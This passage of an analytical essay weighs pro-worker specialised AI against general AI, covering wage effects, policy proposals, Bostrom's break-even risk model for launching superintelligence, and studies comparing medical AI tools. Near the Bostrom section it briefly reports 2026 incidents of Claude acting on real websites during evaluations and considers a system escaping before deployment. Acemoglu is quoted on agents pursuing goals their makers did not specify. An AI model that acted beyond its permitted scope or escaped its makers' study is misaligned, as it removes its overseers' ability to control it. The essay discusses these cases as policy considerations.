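The Aviation Maintenance Technician (AMT) Assistant needs a trained user. The mechanic uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data. The software asks questions, suggests tests and repairs, and completes the paperwork. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. The tool lets mechanics take on rarer and harder faults, which should raise the value of their skill. But it also lets novices do work that used to be reserved for experienced colleagues. Novices' pay should rise, while experienced mechanics' pay could rise or fall.

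AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Pay should rise for those who switch, and nobody's pay falls, because the example assumes that almost nobody does the job yet. That advantage is temporary, because within a few years the first trainees will be experienced spacecraft mechanics and a better version of the tool will bring them new competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this and say it worries them less, since most people dislike competition. Their clearest case of pro-worker AI therefore depends as much on a growing space industry as on the software's design.

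### *The Turing Trap*

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made an earlier version of the argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson distinguishes only between automation and augmentation, and expects more of the gains to go to workers under augmentation. In the more cautious 2026 framework, a technology reliably raises pay only when it also creates new tasks.

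Brynjolfsson's main concern is bargaining power. Employees can insist on a share of a company's earnings and a say in its decisions while it needs knowledge that only they have. Once that knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and do without the employees. Wealth could still be shared widely in an automated economy. But people who depended on this sharing would have little power to stop those in control of the technology from ending it, and they would be trapped because they would have no way to improve their position.

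He also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. Suppose engineers 3,500 years ago had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but would have been far poorer and less healthy than people today. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument against merely automating existing jobs, but a weaker one against AGI, which could presumably invent new goods itself.

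Brynjolfsson criticises "human-like" AI, but he notes that AGI, taken literally, would not be human-like because it would have every kind of intelligence found in any person, animal or machine. He also grants that human-like intelligence has a practical advantage over domain-specific technology, which often fails in unusual circumstances.

Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI will succeed more often as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a collaborator can be less reliable. People expect an automated system to be almost flawless because nobody is there to correct it. An assistant such as a stethoscope can be useful with many more errors because the doctor makes the decision. This argument gets weaker as AI gets more reliable, and in 2026 agents completed long programming projects that would once have seemed to need constant human correction. Collaboration is not always better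 either, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which some combinations of people and AI did worse than one of them alone.

### Why companies might build too little of it

Acemoglu and colleagues have to explain why companies would not buy a tool that makes workers more productive, since it should also be good for the employer. One reason is that managers may care more about their share of the income than about its size. Suppose a successful product earns $100 million, of which $40 million goes to skilled workers who are hard to replace and $60 million to shareholders. A machine that makes the workers easy to replace might cut the total to $95 million but the workers' share to $20 million. Shareholders would then receive $75 million, so they would gain from a technology that made the company less productive. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar reason to prefer automation.

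AI developers also tend to keep going in the direction they started, which economists call path dependence. The leading companies already know how to build and sell software that automates work. Start-ups build on those companies' platforms and often hope to sell to them, so they have reason to make similar products. Workers can add to the problem by resisting tools that require them to learn new skills.

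Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's attachment to AGI. They define AGI as machines that exceed all human capabilities, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. If researchers' highest goal is to build such machines, they will put less effort into helping people do their jobs. A company that expects AGI within a few years may also see little point in buying tools that AGI would make obsolete.

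Brynjolfsson describes more ordinary motives. A researcher who copies a human ability knows that the task is possible and useful, which is harder to know about an ability that nobody has yet. For managers, wages are usually the largest cost, and automating one task and measuring the saving is easier than redesigning a business. When a worker loses her job, the harm can also spread to her family and community, and the employer does not pay for it.

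These explanations are plausible, but the evidence that companies build too little pro-worker AI is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. They also admit that pro-worker tools might simply be harder to build or less profitable. The Brookings version of their abstract says that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", while the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

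### Nine policy directions

The paper suggests nine ways for US governments to encourage pro-worker AI:

- encourage it in health care and education;
- build AI expertise in government;
- direct research grants towards it;
- reward good products through competitive prizes;
- tax hiring and training on the same terms as equipment and software;
- enforce competition law against dominant AI companies;
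- give workers a voice in how AI develops and how employers use it;
- protect workers' expertise from uncompensated use as training data;
- loosen occupational licensing, so that people with better tools may do more kinds of work.

The proposal for health care and education is the most developed. Government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that the US spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92% of school spending up to the age of 18. Governments could use this buying power to set goals for AI and pay for tools that meet them. For example, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, could set payments for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. Such influence has a precedent. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties for hospitals to adopt electronic health records, the proportion with them rose from about 10% to nearly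 all in less than a decade. Officials could easily recognise electronic records, but they would find it harder to tell which AI tools will raise the value of a nurse's skill.

Tax reform avoids this difficulty because no official has to classify the tools. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax code taxes companies much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms. Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 and software can do it for $102. If taxes add $8 to the cost of the worker and nothing to the cost of the software, the company saves $6 by automating, even though the software uses $2 more in resources. Equal taxes would remove this incentive without stopping automation that is cheaper before tax.

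The proposal on training data covers employees as well as artists and writers. Companies train AI on recordings of their employees' work, so experts can end up helping to train the system that replaces them. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more ownership of their expertise, but they do not say who should be paid, or how much. Such a law would also affect pro-worker tools, many of which are trained on experts' past work.

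In a July 2026 essay for *The Humanist Review of AI*, Acemoglu treated a change of outlook as more important than any policy. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) quotes him as writing that the most important tool "is not a silver bullet policy". The Chinese site Huxiu (2026), which published a translation of the essay, lists four supporting measures: equal tax rates for labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market for high-quality data from experts.

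### Whether the category is clear enough to use

The economist Joshua Gans objects that even after reading the paper he does not know what pro-worker AI is, and he finds its definition contradictory. A pro-worker tool is supposed to expand workers' abilities and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same ability makes that expertise less scarce. Education has the same effect. Universal schooling ended the special position of literate people, but few people call it bad for workers.

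Suppose the aircraft assistant is introduced at a maintenance base that employs ten experienced mechanics at $100,000 a year and twenty novices at $60,000, for a total of $2.2 million. The assistant enables the novices to do nearly everything the experienced mechanics do, and eventually all thirty earn the same. If that wage is $75,000, total pay rises to $2.25 million. If it is $70,000, total pay falls to $2.1 million. In both cases the novices gain, the experienced mechanics lose and pay becomes more equal.

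Whether the assistant is pro-worker then depends on whose pay counts, and on how much more maintenance airlines will buy when it becomes cheaper. The software's designer can't control either. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between novices and experts, and call the assistant only "much closer" to pro-worker AI than the automator. But their definition includes no rule for weighing a novice's gain against an expert's loss.

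The framework is more useful for design than Gans allows. A developer can test whether an untrained person with the tool performs as well as a trained one. If so, the tool makes training worthless, as the automator does. A developer can also check whether the tool teaches its users anything and whether it lets them do work that nobody could do before. These tests would distinguish the automator from the assistant before either went on sale. A government could not use them to predict whether wages will rise, which it would need to know before subsidising the assistant to raise workers' pay.

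Gans also says that economists should begin by identifying something the market fails to price, such as pollution from fossil fuels. He thinks most of the nine policies have no clear connection to any such failure. This is a fair criticism of, say, building AI expertise in government, which would be reasonable whatever companies were building. It is less fair to the tax proposal, which addresses a specific bias towards automation. The market also fails to price the harm that job losses do to communities, which Brynjolfsson describes.

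The licensing proposal is a particularly awkward fit. It would help nurse practitioners compete with doctors, which may well be good for patients, but Gans points out that doctors would hardly call it pro-worker. Even *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), a sympathetic article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls Acemoglu's proposals "all too vague".

Another objection is that some jobs are not worth preserving. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), published by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, lists occupations in which few workers are satisfied, such as telemarketing and air cargo handling. ITIF wants machines to do more of this work so that people can move to something better. Acemoglu agrees that automation is welcome when it removes back-breaking work, provided that enough new tasks appear for the people it displaces.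 ITIF assumes more confidently that these people can move to better jobs.

### Acemoglu's objection to pursuing AGI

In August 2026 Acemoglu argued against pursuing AGI in the journal *Nature*. He had explained his position a month earlier in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Conversations with Tyler, 2026). He objects to the attempt to reach AGI through large language models, which he says is "sucking all of our energy and all of our resources". He prefers domain-specific models that learn from high-quality data, and he sees more of this approach in China than in the US. He also worries that one model trained on everything would centralise knowledge and power.

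Acemoglu rejects the idea of a regulator that permits only pro-worker AI. He mainly wants to change the ambitions of technology companies and their founders, with public policy in a supporting role. His proposal would restrict companies much less than Aguirre's compute caps, and companies that already believe in AGI could ignore it.

Acemoglu's argument is partly about timing. In February he and his colleagues called AGI distant and said it was foolish to treat its arrival as certain. In July Cowen asked him whether rapid progress had changed his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu said he would raise it somewhat because the models had improved faster than he expected, although useful applications had developed slowly. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a good reason to invest in tools that help workers now. It is a weaker reason to stop others from pursuing AGI,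 especially if its benefits could be very large.

Acemoglu accepts that AGI could matter for growth, and told Fortune (2026) in June that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". As an alternative, he described a tool that would reliably find and summarise the best research in a field, leave out the worst, and answer the user's questions. This would be a specialised product, but it might need a model with broad knowledge to handle the research and the questions.

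By October Acemoglu had also raised a concern about safety, suggesting that AI agents misbehave because training has given them "distorted intelligence", so that they pursue goals their makers have not fully specified. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, describes Acemoglu's remedy as putting "walls on use" and keeping AI within safe domains. Gans replies that such walls would have prevented most current uses of AI and left experimentation to a few organisations. He would deal with harms as they appear. He admits to a bias, since a very cautious policy might not have allowed his own AI teaching start-up. His approach suits mistakes that people can correct, but it does not address Aguirre's concern about irreversible ones.

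### General models that help and specialised tools that replace

Acemoglu's preference for specialised models is separate from the case for pro-worker AI. He and his colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different way of using technology, "not a fundamentally distinct technology". Several of their examples run on general models. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, uses a large language model to help engineers and electricians diagnose faults. The model learned from reports by the company's engineers, and it reportedly halves the time they need to write a maintenance report. The engineers still check and change its recommendations.

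A general chatbot can also level expertise without being designed to. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Acemoglu (2026) cites an experiment in which access to ChatGPT improved the work of less productive writers. Driverless taxis are specialised, but Acemoglu and colleagues think they could be "the end of the road" for ride-hailing drivers.

Tools built on similar technology can affect workers differently. Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest, explains tasks, suggests products for difficult stains and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon's Flex app gives delivery drivers instructions, monitors them and can end their access to work. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that there is little technical difference between the two. They call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because its makers intend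 to support workers' independence, but they admit that employers could use it for surveillance. Limiting how general a model may be would not prevent such surveillance, though a rule about monitoring might.

There are still practical reasons to build specialised systems for workers. The MIT Sloan School of Management reports that Acemoglu and Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, advise companies to choose domain-specific systems that perform reliably and fit the way experts work. They also recommend features that stop people from trusting AI blindly, such as asking users for their own hypothesis first. A company could follow most of this advice with a general model by adding its own data and keeping an expert in charge, as Schneider Electric did.

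Generality matters more as a system approaches AGI. New tasks have protected workers because people could learn them before machines could do them, but AGI could learn many new tasks as soon as they appeared. If the spacecraft industry grew after AGI arrived, its companies might never need AMT Liftoff to train human experts. AGI could diagnose the faults from the start, leaving people the physical repairs that robots could not yet do.

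## The case for building general systems

The main reason developers give for building AGI is that it could learn almost any task as soon as the task appears, which is also what makes it a threat to workers. They expect it to cure diseases, speed up economic growth, free people from work they dislike, and give everyone the expert help that only some can afford now. These companies would also profit from AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, admits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI companies can look like propagandists when they praise their own technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues separately that people now alive should accept a considerable risk of catastrophe in exchange for the chance of much longer lives.

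### Cures and faster science

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would meet Aguirre's tests for strong autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Many biologists have doubted that AI can do much for them, because software that analyses data cannot improve bad data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool, while he means a "virtual biologist" that would choose the experiments, direct laboratory robots or human staff, and invent new ways of measuring what happens in cells. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several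 of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes generally.

Amodei guesses from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, achieving 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because cells take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. His forecast includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

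The history of CRISPR shows that scientists could have had one important idea sooner, but we can't infer from one case how many comparable ideas remain undiscovered. Amodei's best example of AI outdoing human scientists is AlphaFold, which he acknowledges is a narrow tool, so his argument leaves open how much of this medical progress specialised tools could deliver.

Progress since then has been faster in some sciences than developers expected. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but the 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that this was too cautious for mathematics. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes AI as beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously.

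Unlike a proof, a new drug needs clinical trials. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. He warns that AI will overload regulators unless they change their methods, for instance by accepting simulations in place of some animal tests once they are reliable. A drug designed with a specialised tool would face the same wait, so this reform would help whether societies choose general or specialised AI.

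### Growth, free time and expert help

Amodei expects that AI able to do most cognitive work far better than people would speed up science, technology and business operations, and then help build better AI. *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, who similarly predicts that the gains from faster science and higher productivity "will be enormous". OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds that more work becomes worth doing as useful intelligence gets cheaper. For example, a small museum that would never pay a translator for its whole catalogue might pay a few dollars for software to do it.

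In its June 2026 plan, OpenAI compares AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. People first used electricity for light in the evening, then found new uses for it in pumps, refrigerators and radios. The comparison favours general systems because the same power grid could supply all these appliances. It is less helpful on safety because AI systems, unlike electricity, can choose their next step.

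Altman also predicts that people will have "much more time to enjoy with our families", as quoted in PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing*. But free time is only welcome if people still have an income, and the companies are wary of promising a world without work. OpenAI writes that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Amodei calls lasting job loss undesirable, and worries about an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. He proposes wage insurance for people forced into worse-paid jobs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term income support, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

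One argument for general systems is that they could combine expertise from several fields. A woman who loses her job after a long illness, for example, may need to understand her treatment, contest the dismissal and apply for benefits. Three specialised tools could help her, but she would have to know that she needed all three, and they might not identify that a medical report for one claim also matters to another. A lawyer, a doctor and a financial adviser working together would see the connection, but few people can afford to hire all three. OpenAI wants to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and thinks access to advanced AI should become a basic utility like clean water.

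Much of this help doesn't require AGI. A cheap general assistant that makes fewer mistakes than today's could advise the woman without matching the best lawyers and doctors, and Aguirre would allow it. Expert advice for everyone is a strong argument against insisting on narrow tools, but a weaker one for building AGI. Radical life extension is different because it may need discoveries that nobody has made.

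### Bostrom's gamble for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk those discoveries would justify. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he warned that AI could destroy humanity, and he still takes that danger seriously. His argument doesn't depend on exactly where AGI ends and superintelligence begins, so he doesn't draw a sharp line between them.

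The paper takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal stance would also count everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, along with more exotic matters such as whether the world is a simulation.

Bostrom compares building AGI to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart disease, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. In Bostrom's analogy, going without AGI is like refusing the surgery, which isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

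His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Let *L*₀ be a person's average remaining life without superintelligence, *L*₁ the average with it if all goes well, and *x* the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Never launching gives *L*₀ years. Launching gives *L*₁ years with probability 1 − *x*, and otherwise nothing. Launching therefore gives a longer life on average if

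(1 − *x*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, or *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

For *L*₀, Bostrom takes the global life expectancy of about 73 years, subtracts the median age of a little over 30, and rounds to 40. For *L*₁, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would pass the test, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140 years, more than the 40 in *L*₀.

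The model can also include quality of life. The break-even risk would rise to nearly 99% if life after superintelligence were twice as good, and fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life of ordinary quality.

### What better medicine would change

Bostrom's figure of 40 years assumes roughly the present death rate. Advocates of specialised tools expect those tools to improve medicine too, which would raise *L*₀. The table shows the break-even risk for several values of *L*₀. The 97% is Bostrom's, and the other figures are new calculations using his formula. The third column also applies his medium discount rate, under which a year of life loses 3% of its value for each year it lies in the future.

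| Remaining life without superintelligence | 1,400 years with it | 1,400 years with it, discounted at 3% a year | 120 years with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% | 44% | 67% |
| 60 years | 96% | 34% | 50% |
| 80 years | 94% | 28% | 33% |
| 120 years | 91% | 20% | 0% |

In the second column, even excellent specialised medicine barely changes the break-even risk. Doubling people's remaining years would lower it by only three percentage points. Specialised tools would have to give people another 700 years to bring it down to 50%.

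The last column uses Amodei's more modest forecast of a 150-year lifespan, which would give a 30-year-old another 120 years. The same doubling cuts the break-even risk from 67% to 33%. If tools also extended lifespans to 150 years, the break-even risk would fall to zero.

The dispute is therefore mostly about ageing, not cancer or heart disease. Suppose that superintelligence would certainly stop ageing if it went well, and that specialised tools had a 10% chance of doing the same. *L*₀ would then average 176 years and the break-even risk would be 87%. If the tools had a 50% chance, the break-even risk would be 49%. A critic cannot answer Bostrom by promising only better cancer drugs, and needs to argue that tools could stop ageing too, that AGI probably couldn't, or that he is wrong to give a person's thousandth year the same weight as the next one. The last point matters because even a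 modest discount rate more than halves the break-even risk, as the third column shows.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's later models drop the choice between now and never. Launching later gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe at a given moment and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

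*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) > *m*₀ − *m*₁.

The main drawback of waiting another year is the 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. The benefit is that the risk falls during that year. When the risk is already low, research can't reduce it by enough to justify the wait.

Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk and research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formulas then give the following delays, where each row adds an assumption to the one above.

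| Assumption | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years lose 3% of their value a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because the extra centuries count for less. A better life afterwards shortens it, but even if that life were infinitely good, the best delay here would be about three and a half years, because another year of research would still improve the odds of reaching it.

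The length of delay that is justified also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version, research that halved the 50% risk each year would justify a delay of just under four years, because the work would soon be done. Research that cut it by only 1% a year would justify no delay, because waiting would achieve too little. By this reasoning, someone who thinks safety research is nearly hopeless should want AGI sooner, unless the risk is so high that never launching it would be better.

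The last row reflects a common dislike of gambling with one's life. As Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He therefore gives later years less weight, using a curve from research on how people value length of life. This correction is weaker than it sounds, because applying the same curve to the original choice between 40 years and 1,400, without discounting, still makes a 93% risk of death acceptable. A formula that matches people's attitude to a coin toss can still be a poor guide to a gamble on living for 1,400 years, which nobody has ever faced.

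Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worse off (prioritarianism). People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many will die before a later one. Giving them priority usually favours an earlier date. It would favour a much later one if life beyond about 70 added little, since the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks people mistake the illness and loneliness of old age for a lack of value in the years themselves. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

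### Tools now and AGI later

Societies could use specialised tools now and decide about AGI later, which is roughly what Aguirre proposes. Better medicine matters far more to the decision to wait than to the choice between building AGI now and never building it. If tools doubled *L*₀ to 80 years, the best delay in the first row of the table above would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. This calculation is not in the paper either, but Bostrom makes the same point with a more extreme example. If ageing were about to slow by 90%, he writes, people might sensibly postpone AGI for 50 years, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

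He accepts that specialised AI could in principle bring this about, but doubts that it would happen quickly, because clinical trials take a long time and treatments spread slowly around the world. The same obstacles would slow treatments discovered by superintelligence, though he assumes in his models that these take effect at once. But this matters little to the original threshold, since the break-even risk would still be 96% if the treatments arrived ten years after the launch.

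The timing of any wait is a harder problem for the tools-first plan. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which safety methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress for weeks or months then, followed by perhaps a year of fairly fast progress before the gains tail off. In his models, the best course is therefore often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In some cases, it even includes speeding up the work beforehand.

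In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but they run repeated tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. Rather than fixing a launch date in advance, they do better to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can expose a system that is far riskier.

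Bostrom's result therefore supports postponing the decision to deploy AGI, but not stopping before anyone builds it. It also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at deployment. This is doubtful, because in the 2026 incidents Claude acted on real websites during evaluations and internal use. If a more capable system could escape or do serious damage while its makers were still studying it, part of the pause would have to come before they built it, which would favour Aguirre's order of events.

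Both plans need someone who can wait. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and the best pause in his models sometimes lasts years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares rival developers with a single planner acting for everyone. Only the planner can wait until the expected gain outweighs the possible ruin. Among the rivals, the developers who most fear a careless competitor have the strongest reason to race.

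Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so people refuse to pause again when it would help more. Governments might exempt their military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Most of these dangers grow with the length of the pause, so they are a stronger argument against building only specialised tools for decades than against pausing for a few months of testing.

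Some developers now favour a form of delay. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could slow the most advanced work when necessary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up. These limits would apply above human level, so OpenAI could still build AGI.

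### Future people, unequal gains and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the attitude of Bostrom's and Amodei's recent papers reckless. He objects first to leaving out future generations. Extinction would prevent all their lives, and many people now alive care about that. A small change to the formula shows how much depends on it. Suppose someone values the survival of humanity as much as *W* extra years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive without superintelligence. The break-even risk becomes

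(*L*₁ − *L*₀)/(*L*₁ + *W*).

With Bostrom's figures, it falls from 97% to 49% if *W* is 1,400 years, and to 12% if *W* is 10,000 years. Counting every possible future person supports Aguirre's case for a long delay, and Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2003.

Bostrom does state openly that his analysis considers only people now alive, and that it does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets him make a reckless case without taking responsibility for it. That criticism is fair when applied to the paper's closing advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which policymakers could easily adopt without noticing the restriction. Superintelligence might also protect future generations from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, which would be a reason to build it eventually.

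Superintelligence may not provide the hoped-for protection from other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that it would speed up destructive discoveries along with useful ones. He worries about cheap, simple methods that would let a small group cause a global catastrophe, and an obedient AI could help such a group find one. Bostrom's simplest models omit this risk because they assume that a successful launch ends the danger. Nielsen's argument also applies to specialised tools if they speed up the same sciences, though the danger is less urgent if the resulting progress is slower.

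Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance, that AI kills everyone in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years, though he has no survey to support this. Bostrom anticipates this objection, replying that people may misjudge their interests or have different beliefs about the risk. He also considers people's concern for their families, but thinks it roughly cancels out because a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. This argument covers concern for living relatives but not a wish for humanity to continue.

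The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the share of humanity that dies. Killing 95% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then count as worthwhile under the formula, because the average life would rise from 40 years to 70. In a less extreme case, a launch goes well but gives long life to only one person in ten, and the other nine share the risk without gaining any years. Bostrom's models assume that everyone benefits, and he leaves most questions about how the gains are shared outside the paper. OpenAI and Amodei both say that the gains should be widely shared, but their saying so doesn't guarantee that anyone will receive treatment.

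Even with equal access, people would disagree about when to launch. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch once the risk is below 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is below 13%.

A heart patient can weigh these odds and refuse surgery, but launching AGI would expose everyone to the risk, including those who had refused. Häggström says that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a permanent ban. A supporter of Bostrom could answer that delay also imposes a risk without consent, on patients who would have chosen the gamble and will die waiting. This answer is much weaker if specialised tools could also save those patients.

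## Whether specialised tools can deliver the same benefits

Specialised tools could save the patients in Bostrom's argument only if they can produce the treatments those patients need. So far, the evidence differs by field. Specialised systems predict the shapes of proteins and help radiologists find cancer, while general models lead in mathematics and theoretical physics. In clinical medicine, where doctors can already choose between the two, studies have produced conflicting results about which is better.

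### Why general training can help in a single field

Many AI researchers expect general systems to beat specialised ones, and they often trace this view to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

Sutton's first example is chess. Researchers who had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs were dismayed in 1997, when a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems containing expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that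 built-in knowledge helps at first, but that methods able to use more computing eventually do better because computing keeps getting cheaper.

Sutton, however, uses "general" to describe methods such as search and learning, which researchers can apply to many problems. The systems in his examples each worked in one domain. AlphaFold, though highly specialised, fits his lesson because it learned from data. The case for one model that does everything also depends on the claim that training on many subjects makes a model better at each.

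General training may help a model do specialised work because different jobs share skills. A model that summarises hospital notes has to treat "no evidence of pneumonia" as ruling pneumonia out, and it can learn how negation works from any kind of text. General training also provides far more data. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, learned from 400 million image-text pairs. MedCLIP, a medical counterpart, had 570,000. Reasoning can carry over as well. Developers can train a model to work step by step on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and then use it for diagnosis, where checking is slow and expensive.

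Specialised systems keep an advantage when their data look nothing like the text and pictures on the web. They can also react faster, which matters when a driverless car has a fraction of a second to brake. Approval is simpler too, because a regulator has only one use to test.

Small specialised models are also cheap to run. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a November test of fourteen language models on 3,076 medical questions. The smallest, Google's MedGemma 4B, has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It answered 78.1% of the questions correctly and beat three of the five small models from other developers. MedGemma 27B scored 84.7%, ahead of two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. A clinic could run the smaller version on a good laptop, without sending patients' records to anyone.

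Google made MedGemma by giving its general model Gemma 3 further medical training, so it is not a purely medical product. Developers of general models also see a use for this kind of specialisation. OpenAI offers research organisations GPT-Rosalind, a "purpose-built life-science model", alongside its general models. This suggests that general training is not always enough.

### Answering doctors' questions

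In 2024, specialised systems were clearly better than general language models at answering clinical questions. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to 2–10% of questions. OpenEvidence, which draws on the medical literature, did so for 24%, and ChatRWD, which can run a new comparative study on demand, did so for 58%. The general models sometimes invented facts or relied on poor sources, and they had no information published after their training. General models have since gained web search, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to current ones.

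Two studies from June 2026 tested newer models and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, reported on 12 June that general models beat both OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) explains that the researchers began with 500 questions from two standard tests and used three AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that general models had seen the answers in training, so the researchers added 100 based on physicians' real questions and had physicians judge the answers.

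Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Without knowing which systems had written them, each physician compared two answers for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
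| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions | 100, from an organisation's version of ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
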